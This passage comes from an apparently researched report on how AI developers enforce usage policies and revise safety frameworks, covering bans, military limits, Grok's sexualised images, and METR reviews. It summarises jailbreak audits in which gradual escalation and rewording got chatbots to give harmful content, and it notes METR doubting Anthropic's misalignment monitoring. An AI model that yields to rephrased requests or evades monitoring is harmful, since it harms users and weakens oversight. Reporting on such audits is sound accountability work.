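Bans rose nearly eightfold between the last two periods, and Anthropic doesn't explain why. It may have gained users, improved its detection, or faced a wave of fake accounts. Many of the bans may also have nothing to do with misuse. For example, Anthropic bans people for signing up from countries it doesn't serve, but doesn't say how many of the 11.4 million bans were for that reason. In August 2025, its page mentioned only breaches of the usage policy. By January 2026, it also listed breaches of other terms. If Anthropic began counting those bans when the page changed, that could explain some of the rise in late 2025, but not the much larger one in 2026.

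Even if a count of banned accounts covered only misuse, readers could learn little about enforcement from it without knowing the number of breaches. For example, a developer could ban four times as many accounts in the second year and still be enforcing its policy much less effectively, if breaches had grown far more than fourfold.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that broke the policy | 1 million | 10 million |
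| Accounts banned for it | 500,000 | 2 million |
| Share of offenders banned | 50% | 20% |

An outside auditor could estimate what share of offenders a developer catches by reading the conversations of a random sample of accounts. If 200 of 10,000 sampled accounts had broken the policy and the developer had banned 50 of those, it would be catching about a quarter of offenders. The audit would need strict privacy safeguards, but the developer's own reviewers already read some conversations.

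Appeals give a rough indication of how often people are banned who did nothing wrong. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of those appealed, up from about 4% in late 2024. At least 42,000 bans were therefore wrong by Anthropic's own standards. If bans that nobody appealed were wrong just as often, there would be about 1.2 million wrongful bans in total. The true number is probably well below that, because someone with a good case is more likely to appeal than a spammer who can open another account.

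OpenAI explains much of its enforcement through case studies. By October 2025, it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its policies, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used ChatGPT to write social media posts and code for automating logins. These reports show that OpenAI sometimes investigates in depth, but they don't show what share of offenders it catches. Some investigations also start with outside leads. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam operation after a lead from WhatsApp, according to *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

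Comparing developers is also hard. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2026, while Anthropic made 15,079. The gap may only reflect ChatGPT's larger audience. American law also requires companies to report such material once they know of it, so the counts only partly reflect how seriously each company takes its own policy. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found similar problems with social media companies, which choose what to count, often leave their methods unexplained and rarely let outsiders check the results.

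A ban may also achieve little. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026) reports that OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's conversations months earlier, and that about a dozen employees reviewed the account. Some wanted to tell the police, but OpenAI's leaders decided that the case did not meet the company's threshold of a "credible and imminent" threat. After the attack, OpenAI said that it had banned the account in June 2025 and that the attacker had opened a second one. The ban would count as successful enforcement in the statistics. OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for contacting the police. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also describes operators who use several models, so misuse can continue on a rival's model after a ban.

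### Testing chatbots against the rules

Outsiders can't read other people's conversations with a chatbot, but they can send it prohibited requests and see how it responds. Steel and colleagues, at McGill University's Media Ecosystem Observatory, had an AI system play a determined user who starts with a harmless question and gradually works towards a harmful one. They ran 420 of these conversations, in English and French, and in 145 (35%) the chatbot ended up fully providing the harmful content.

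The results varied widely between companies. Through the interface for software developers, the attacks succeeded in 62% of runs against both Gemini and ChatGPT, but in only 2% against Anthropic's Claude Haiku. In the consumer apps, they succeeded in 67% of runs against Gemini, 38% against ChatGPT and 5% against Meta AI. Each figure appears to rest on about 60 runs, which is too few to distinguish Gemini's two results but enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the gap between 2% and 62%. ChatGPT's app often ran a different model from the one tested through the developer interface, so the app's lower rate doesn't prove that its extra safeguards work.

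Steel and colleagues conclude that weak safeguards are a design choice rather than a technical limit. The low rates for Claude and Meta AI support this, but the audit didn't penalise excessive caution, so a chatbot that refused every question would have had a perfect score.

The audit is only indirect evidence about acceptable-use policies, because it tested categories of harm from a Canadian bill rather than the companies' own rules. The two overlap somewhat, since 26 of the 30 policies in Klyman's study prohibit harassment. But a successful attack shows only that the model failed to refuse. To test enforcement, auditors would also need to see whether the company then suspended the account that made the requests.

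Customers can publish their own versions of ChatGPT in OpenAI's GPT Store, and OpenAI reviews them before release. In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) sent five test requests to each of 782 chatbots in the store and used a language model to check the answers against OpenAI's rules. They found that 58.7% broke a rule at least once. The rate was 98% for romantic chatbots, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for those about cybersecurity.

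These figures don't describe the whole store, because the researchers found the chatbots by searching for words such as "girlfriend" and "homework". The figures also make breaches look more frequent than they are, because a chatbot failed if it broke a rule once in five attempts. If every chatbot broke a rule in 16% of its answers, about 58% would fail. The researchers also had to expand OpenAI's brief rules. OpenAI forbids chatbots "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship", but the researchers counted any romantic role-play, so a chatbot with another purpose could fail because of one flirtatious answer.

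Rodriguez and colleagues also sent the same requests to ordinary ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and it got the same verdict as the customised chatbot in 93% of cases. For example, many of the academic chatbots failed because they wrote whole essays on request, and ordinary ChatGPT did the same. OpenAI can hardly expect its customers to prevent behaviour that it hasn't removed from the underlying model.

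OpenAI's failure to remove the romantic chatbots is harder to excuse, because many advertised a purpose it prohibits and anyone could find them by searching the store for "girlfriend". The researchers emailed OpenAI their evidence, and five days later OpenAI told them to report each chatbot separately on a public form. Two weeks after that, seven had disappeared from the store. If the researchers reported all 459 chatbots that failed their tests, OpenAI removed about 1.5% of them. Cost can't be the main obstacle, because the researchers spent only $10.06 on testing and judging all 782 chatbots.

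Other studies seem to test chatbots against stated rules but measure something else. *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) is a longer account of the study by Moreno and Aaronson. The researchers searched four developers' websites and technical reports for words such as "fair" and "accountable". These words made up about 0.4% of the three technical reports they could obtain. None of the four companies named anyone on its website as accountable for irresponsible behaviour. The researchers also asked the chatbots how their developers had trained them to respect users' rights, but never tried to make the chatbots break a rule. They accept that chatbots predict words instead of reporting what they know. They still think the answers reflect the companies' priorities, but the answers could equally reflect the companies' publicity.

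*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) tested the behaviour of four models against the rules they stated when asked, not the policies their developers publish. The models' behaviour matched their stated rules between 25% and 80% of the time. One of the four, DeepSeek-V3.1, also judged some of the answers, which makes the comparison less reliable. The more useful result for policy enforcement is that refusals depended heavily on wording. GPT-4.1 refused 67% of a set of harmful requests but only 23% of reworded versions. A developer that relies on refusals alone will therefore miss many users who rephrase a request.

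### Limits on military use

Some developers have revised restrictions instead of enforcing them. In January 2024, OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy, as Klyman notes. In November 2024, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use its Llama models, whose licence otherwise forbids military use. In February 2025, Google dropped a 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. None of these companies broke its current policy by selling to the military afterwards.

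OpenAI said it wanted simpler rules and that the old ban had left it unclear whether useful national security work, such as protecting software from hackers, was allowed. Meta argued that America and its allies would benefit if open American models became the world standard. Google's leaders wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments that share their values. These reasons may be sincere, but the changes also opened a large market to the companies.

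A few days before Meta's announcement, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on Llama, despite the ban. Meta couldn't stop them because they had downloaded the model. In practice, the ban restrained American contractors who worried about licences more than it restrained the Chinese military.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that four companies, including Anthropic, have dropped earlier bans on military use and weakened their pledges to pause development if their models become too dangerous. But Anthropic kept two narrower limits, refusing to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control.

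In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes. It said it had no plans to use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, but that a supplier should not decide what the military may do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons and that such surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of a company's products in military contracts.

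Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, but its finance chief told a court in March that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, because other customers might leave too. The refusal also brought Anthropic favourable publicity, and Claude soon became the most popular free app in Apple's US App Store.

Courts have disagreed over the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law from the Pentagon's, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability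 to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic sought a rehearing on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), but the ruling still stood as of mid-November.

That argument is a problem for any developer with military customers, because enforcing a limit requires some control over the model or some knowledge of how the customer uses it. If the government treats such control as a threat, a developer may have to choose between accepting a limit it can't enforce and losing the contract.

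OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth's announcement. It said the deal excluded mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, but the agreement also allowed use for all lawful purposes. It isn't obvious which term would prevail if the military wanted to do something lawful that OpenAI considered mass domestic surveillance.

Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits doesn't prove that its customers kept to them. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised the company's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians. Even if Claude played a part, the strike would not necessarily have breached Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons, because a person may have chosen the target. Outsiders cannot check how the military uses Claude on classified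 networks.

### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

Microsoft's terms forbid customers from using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025, after press reports about its work for the Israeli military, the company said a review had found no evidence that its cloud and AI services had been used to harm people in Gaza. It conceded that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

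In August, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft ordered a second review, which found evidence supporting parts of the report. On 25 September, the company announced that it had cut off a unit of Israel's defence ministry from some cloud storage and AI services.

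Microsoft enforced its rule against a powerful customer, but its own monitoring had not found the breach. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company respects its customers' privacy and had not looked at their data. He credited The Guardian with information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself. The action was limited, since Microsoft continued to work with other parts of the Israeli military. The press reports may not have been the only reason it acted, because its own staff had protested for months.

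### Sexualised images from Grok

xAI's own chatbot, Grok, made material that the company's acceptable-use policy prohibits. The policy bans pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. In late December 2025, users of X, the social network xAI owns, began asking Grok to undress women in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

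Not all of these images broke xAI's policy, because the group's definition of "sexualised" included pictures of adults in swimwear. The images of children broke it much more clearly. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Acceptable-use policies normally hold users responsible in this way, but xAI ran the model, owned the network and could have blocked the requests. Klyman had warned in 2024 that these policies shift responsibility from developers to users.

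On 9 January 2026, after regulators in several countries had demanded action, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Five days later, the company said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after these changes found that it still produced sexualised images most of the time, even when they told it that the person pictured had not consented.

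### Why did some limits hold?

Visibility alone doesn't explain why some limits held and others failed. Microsoft could plausibly claim that it hadn't seen the breach, but Grok's images were on xAI's own network for anyone to see. In the formula from the first section, xAI's chance of exposure (p) was close to 100%, but the loss it faced (L) was at first too small to make it act. It acted when regulators threatened to impose a larger one.

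Commercial interest explains more about when developers enforce their policies. A romantic chatbot attracts users to OpenAI's store, and xAI had promoted a "spicy" setting for Grok's image generator months before the scandal. Military contracts gave OpenAI, Meta and Google a reason to rewrite their rules. Microsoft, by contrast, could cut off services to one Israeli military unit without giving up the rest of its business with the Israeli military.

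Anthropic doesn't fit this pattern, since it kept its limits despite serious harm to the company. It may not have foreseen that harm at the start, because the government had never publicly given an American company this designation before. Giving in would also have damaged Anthropic, which attracts staff and customers partly through its reputation for caution and could not have dropped the limits in secret during such a public dispute. Its leaders may simply have believed that both uses were wrong, in which case they might have refused even if the company had never published a limit.

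Specific wording may have helped Anthropic defend its limits. They covered two particular uses, whereas the bans that OpenAI and Meta relaxed covered military work in general, including uses few people would object to, such as translating documents or fixing software. A broad ban gives a company more reasons to revise it. But Grok's rule against sexualising children was also specific, and it failed.

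There are too few cases to tell which of these differences mattered most. As with the newspaper scandals, cases that never became public are missing.

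## Do frontier AI developers keep their safety commitments or rewrite them?

In a frontier safety framework, a developer restricts itself rather than its customers, by promising to take precautions if its models become dangerous enough. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, as summarised in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The framework sets two danger levels for each kind of risk OpenAI tracks. A model is "High" if it makes severe harm more likely by a known route, such as a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. It is "Critical" if it opens up a new route, such as a model that could help an expert design a new kind of weapon. OpenAI must have security controls and safeguards against misuse when a model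 reaches High, and must halt development when one reaches Critical.

OpenAI decides for itself whether a model has reached either level. The institute found no clear link between the levels and particular test scores, and OpenAI's leaders can overrule the internal group that advises them on safety. If they rate a model below High, they can release it without the extra safeguards and still follow the framework as they read it, and outsiders would struggle to prove a breach.

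Other frameworks have the same weakness. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria, mostly adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These scores measure how much companies promise, not whether they keep their promises. But most companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, which is a hard commitment to break.

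Companies outside the top five developers made the strongest promise on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that these companies face less pressure to act on what they publish. A company can easily promise to stop at a danger level that its models are nowhere near.

### The White House commitments

The most detailed study of whether AI companies keep their promises covers an earlier set, the eight voluntary commitments that 15 companies made to the White House in 2023 and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 indicators and searched for public evidence on each up to the end of 2024. The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 13.3%.

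| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can do and their risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share safety information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Test models for dangerous behaviour | 35% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders for finding flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 17% |

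Wang and colleagues give the last figure as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The difference comes from Palantir, which they list among the 11 companies with no points for security but give all three points in their score sheet.

One of the three security points is for a programme to detect insider threats, such as an employee who plans to steal the weights. Two researchers each searched a company's published documents for evidence of such a programme. Anthropic mentions one in its security standard, so it got the point. The researchers found no mention of one from OpenAI, so it didn't get that point, but it earned the other two by describing its secure research environment and access controls. OpenAI may well have had an insider programme, since a company gains little by telling potential thieves how it watches them. Several of the 11 companies also do little model development, so they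 had few weights to protect. The 17% therefore estimates how much the companies disclosed about security, and is a poor guide to how secure they were.

Publishing nothing does count against a company on the commitment to report publicly, as it did with the AI Elections Accord. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps promote the models. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got the point for reporting their safety evaluations. Some of the other 11 may not have had to report, because the commitments covered only new models more powerful than those that already existed. The first seven signatories had promised to report only on models more powerful than the industry's best existing model.

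The two researchers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, partly because the wording of some commitments left it unclear what they required. For instance, companies promised to work on "protecting children", and Meta earned that point by working with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The study can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did, because it has no scores from before they signed. The seven companies that signed first, in July 2023, averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business practices better, in which case their higher scores may reflect what they would have done without signing. A few changes are more likely to have come from the commitments. For example, OpenAI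 and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The institute did not exist when they signed, so this testing was new, but they might have agreed to it without the commitments.

### Who published a framework after Seoul?

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed a new set of commitments at a summit in Seoul, published in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Four more joined later. The companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes them, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. They also promised to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. It is easy to check whether they met that deadline.

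The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the original sixteen companies after the deadline. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, summarises the results as six companies meeting the commitments, four partly meeting them and six falling short. So at most ten of the sixteen, and probably fewer, published an adequate framework on time.

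By December 2025, twelve companies had published a safety framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Ten of the twelve were original signatories. The other six original signatories (IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) had published nothing. The number was also six at the February deadline, so it seems that hardly any company that missed it caught up later. Counting the companies that signed later, eight of the twenty signatories had no framework.

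Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had not published a safety framework when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026. In the Axios article *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral said the institute's approach penalises companies that release their models' weights, since their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. This may be a fair objection to safety frameworks, but Mistral had promised to publish one.

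The Seoul commitments probably led some companies to publish safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced more than half of the existing frameworks in 2025, the year of the deadline. Anthropic had published its first in 2023, before the commitments were made. It is much harder to find out whether the frameworks published in 2025 affected how those companies built and released models.

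### What the developers rewrote

The Future of Life Institute's index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Developers have loosened other promises too. The table gives examples from the index and from Stelling and colleagues, who compared successive versions of the companies' safety frameworks.

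| Developer and subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on pausing | A commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | "Recommendations for industry-wide safety", which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone |
| Google DeepMind, on its written case that a model is safe | "Will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models" | "May be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" |
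| Google DeepMind, on AI that speeds up AI research | "Substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "Substantially accelerating from historical rates" |
| xAI, on telling law enforcement about a threat | A promise to notify "immediately" | "We may notify" |

Small changes in wording can make a promise much harder to check. Google DeepMind's earlier wording gave a figure of 2x and a range of years, so an outsider with the right data could have worked out whether its models had reached the danger level. The new wording is only "substantially", and the company can decide what that means. xAI similarly replaced "will" with "may", so it now complies whether or not it calls the police.

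Anthropic made the largest change, in February 2026, when it released the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It had promised to pause if it lacked the safeguards a model required. It now promises only to consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors do. The old promise already had an exception, however. Stelling and colleagues quote an earlier clause that let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival had released a similar model without them, provided Anthropic's own model added little to the overall risk. Anthropic would then also have to acknowledge the danger and invest in persuading the American government to act.

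Other developers have similar clauses. Google DeepMind's new version lets it justify releasing a model by arguing that the model adds little risk beyond what rivals' models already pose. Meta's 2025 framework reserved its highest danger level for models that would "uniquely enable" an attack, so a model no more dangerous than a competitor's would not reach that level.

### Why they changed their minds

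The main reason developers give is their rivals' conduct. Google DeepMind argued in its February 2025 framework that some precautions benefit society much less unless the whole industry adopts them. If one developer pauses and four others carry on, the dangerous model still arrives a few months later, and the most cautious developer has lost its influence over how the others build it. The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' trade body, has warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage.

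Companies have also rewritten their commitments because they have learned more about the risks. They set some thresholds before anyone had built a model that came close to them, and testing has since shown that some were hard to measure. Defenders of flexibility add that rigid commitments can distort a company's judgement, because staff have a strong reason to conclude that a model hasn't reached a threshold if reaching it would force the company to stop.

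Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes by xAI and Google DeepMind, but noted that Anthropic explained its own changes at length.

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for much stricter control of advanced AI, and Axios points out that several of the seven experts who graded the companies share its concerns. This matters more for the grades than for the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new versions of a framework. One of the seven, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said in the institute's summary that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That claim goes further than the evidence, because the new wording only allows a company to release a model that it would have had to hold back under the old wording. The company might still choose not to release it.

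By mid-2026, several developers had said they would support a pause on different terms. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the institute, all three developers would stop only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

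Promises that depend on rivals can also weaken one another. Suppose every developer promises to release a model only if it is at most 10% riskier than the riskiest model already available. Each release at that limit raises the limit for the next, so after eight releases the riskiest model is more than twice as risky as at the start (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1), even though every developer has kept its promise. The real clauses are vaguer, and developers may not use them to the full, but the clauses don't limit the total increase in risk.

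### When is it fair to revise a commitment?

A developer that never revised its framework would keep some rules that turned out to be wrong. Suppose it promised extra safeguards for any model that scored above 80% on a virology exam, and a trial then showed that people using such a model did no better in the laboratory than people using a search engine. Raising the threshold would be sensible, and outsiders could read the trial to check the reasoning.

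The conduct of rivals is a weaker reason for giving up a promise to pause. All four companies had rivals when they made the promise, and a pledge to stop alone matters only if others carry on. A company may have expected its rivals or the government to follow its example, and found that they didn't. It should then admit that it misjudged them, but it could also have made the pledge conditional on their following. Because it didn't, it enjoyed a reputation for being willing to stop alone, then gave up the promise before the public could find out whether it would.

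If a company loosens a limit a week before releasing a model that would have exceeded it, the result is the same as a breach, whereas a change made a year before any of its models could reach the limit gives outsiders time to object. A company could announce that any weakening will take effect only after, say, six months. This would still allow it to correct mistakes, but not to rewrite a limit to let a particular model through.

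Stelling and colleagues recommend that developers publish a log of changes with the reasons for each. Without one, readers can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or is backing out of a commitment. Anthropic did well by this standard in February 2026, but the change freed it from the most demanding promise it had made. Google DeepMind and xAI made smaller changes but left readers to find them by comparing documents.

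Revision also makes compliance figures misleading, because a developer that drops each limit shortly before it becomes inconvenient will never break its current framework. Companies have let inconvenient climate targets disappear in a similar way. Legal penalties could make this worse. California can now fine a large developer for violating its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

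But a developer that revises a published promise can face criticism. Anthropic had to defend its change publicly, and the institute's reviewers accused it of having "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If the pause pledge had been an internal rule, Anthropic could have dropped it without outsiders noticing. The prospect of such criticism may have delayed Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge.

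### Have frameworks changed what developers release?

Developers have added safeguards when a model came close to a published danger level. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with tighter security and extra protection against questions about chemical and biological weapons, because it could no longer rule out that its policy required them. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having reached its framework's High level for biology, although it had no definite evidence of this, and turned on the safeguards required at that level. Both companies chose caution when unsure, even though they were judging their own models.

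These steps disrupted business much less than a pause would have, because the companies could still sell the models, though filters annoy some legitimate users, such as biologists. A company might add such filters even without a framework, since it would be blamed if its chatbot helped someone make a weapon. The frameworks probably affected when the safeguards arrived and what they covered, because in both cases the company took the measures it had already set out for that danger level.

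Anthropic went further with Mythos, a model that found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and browsers and wrote working attacks on them. The company restricted access to Mythos, and in June 2026 it released a successor with more safeguards, Fable 5, to the public. This is the clearest case of a developer holding back a valuable product because of its dangers. It isn't clear that the published framework was the reason, since a company without one would also have good reason not to sell the public a tool for breaking into computers. The institute's summary lists thresholds for hacking in a separate document that Anthropic wrote to comply with new laws, and doesn't mention any in the *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

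Governments also restrict models, which makes the effect of developers' frameworks even harder to isolate. Within days of Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it on national security grounds. A count of the models that developers chose to delay or restrict would have to exclude such cases.

### Anthropic reaches one of its own thresholds

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, which applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. It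 also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A company that wanted to avoid the threshold could have waited for firmer evidence, so this counts in favour of compliance. But Anthropic made the announcement just after an outside assessment by METR, in a document where misleading investors can be illegal. The assessment and securities law both made it riskier to stay silent about the threshold its framework had set.

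The announcement did not lead to a general pause. The same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and governments could block risky training, but Amodei opposed a general pause. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back. If the company was still undecided two weeks after meeting the threshold, then meeting it did not by itself determine what Anthropic would do. That fits the third version of its policy, which no longer obliges it to stop on its own. Under a firm pause pledge, outsiders could have asked whether Anthropic had stopped or had the required safeguards, but they now have much less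 to hold it to.

### Do developers act on what outsiders find?

A developer that follows its safety framework should respond when an outsider finds a danger the framework covers. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026) reviewed 449 evaluation reports from governments, academics and testing organisations, and identified 211 findings of possible hazards under developers' own frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), the study found no public record of a specific and proportionate response by the company, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model.

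Companies probably ignored a smaller share of findings than the study suggests, because the researchers counted a response only if the company had publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding. If a developer quietly fixed a flaw in its next model, the researchers would have recorded no response, just as Wang and colleagues recorded a zero for a company that did not disclose its security practices. The 25 recorded responses are therefore a minimum. They show that developers sometimes act on outside findings, but public records don't show how often.

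The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

Outside reviewers have also begun to check developers' own claims about risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk from its models among the first audits of this kind. Most outside testing still focuses on what a model can do, with little attention to how the company manages the danger. According to Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic promised roughly annual outside reviews of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether those procedures worked.

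Reviewers also depend on the companies they review. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most reviewers have had no access to developers' live internal systems, so they can't easily judge whether a company's internal safeguards are good enough. The Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay outside testers, which could make the testers less independent. METR saw internal data in its November assessment of Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that releasing it could help other developers move faster, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence.

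METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

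METR agreed with Anthropic's report that the risk in July was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, so someone who read only Anthropic's report would have had too much confidence in the company's precautions. If METR is right, the risk will rise as the models improve unless the safeguards improve too.

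## What do studies of corporate ethics codes and voluntary pledges show?

AI developers have had safety frameworks for only about three years, but companies in other industries have published rules for their own conduct for decades. A company's code of ethics gives managers and staff rules on matters such as bribes, conflicts of interest and honest accounting. Industries have also pledged to pollute less, and companies have set targets for cutting their emissions. Researchers have followed some of these promises for ten years or more, long enough to see whether companies kept them.

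Studies of whether corporate ethics codes work have found mixed results. Kaptein and Schwartz collected 79 of these studies in *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* and sorted them by result.

| Result | Share of the 79 studies |
|---|---|
| Codes are effective | 35% |
| Codes have a weak effect | 16% |
| No significant relationship | 33% |
| Mixed results | 14% |
| Codes could do harm | One study |

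The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Some researchers count a statement of values as a code, while others count only specific rules. Some ask whether a code reduces fraud, and others whether it improves the company's reputation. One pair of researchers tested how codes affected social diversity without checking whether the codes mentioned diversity.

The results also depend on who answers the questions. Questionnaires give more favourable results than other methods, especially when they ask managers to rate their own company's code. In a 1980 survey, 91% of managers were satisfied with their company's code, but their satisfaction doesn't show whether employees followed it. Studies of students give less favourable results, perhaps because many test decisions that students make immediately after reading a code.

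Only four of the 79 studies used fairly objective data. One examined 485 American manufacturers and the civil actions that four federal agencies took against them between 1973 and 1980. Companies with codes did slightly better, but the difference could have been chance. Kaptein and Schwartz add that fear of legal action gives a company an extra reason to adopt a code. A code could therefore prevent some offences and still look useless in a comparison like this one.

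Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport had 25% less damage to its vehicles six months after it introduced a code. Unlike most of the other studies, this one measured conduct, but it covered only one airport, and the damage may have fallen for other reasons. Kaptein, who co-wrote the study, had helped more than 40 companies develop their codes while at the consultancy KPMG.

### Why two meta-analyses disagree

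Counting how many studies found an effect and how many didn't can hide a small effect. Suppose codes improve behaviour by a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores vary), and a researcher compares 100 people at companies with a code to 100 at companies without one. A study of that size would miss the effect about 70% of the time, so most such studies would find no effect even though codes worked.

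A meta-analysis avoids this problem by combining the studies' numbers and giving more weight to the more precise ones. Schell-Busey (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, a dissertation at the University of Maryland, drew on 36 studies from before 2004. For each comparison of people or companies with and without a code, she calculated or estimated

effect size = (average score with a code − average score without) / standard deviation

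where a higher score means more ethical answers or conduct.

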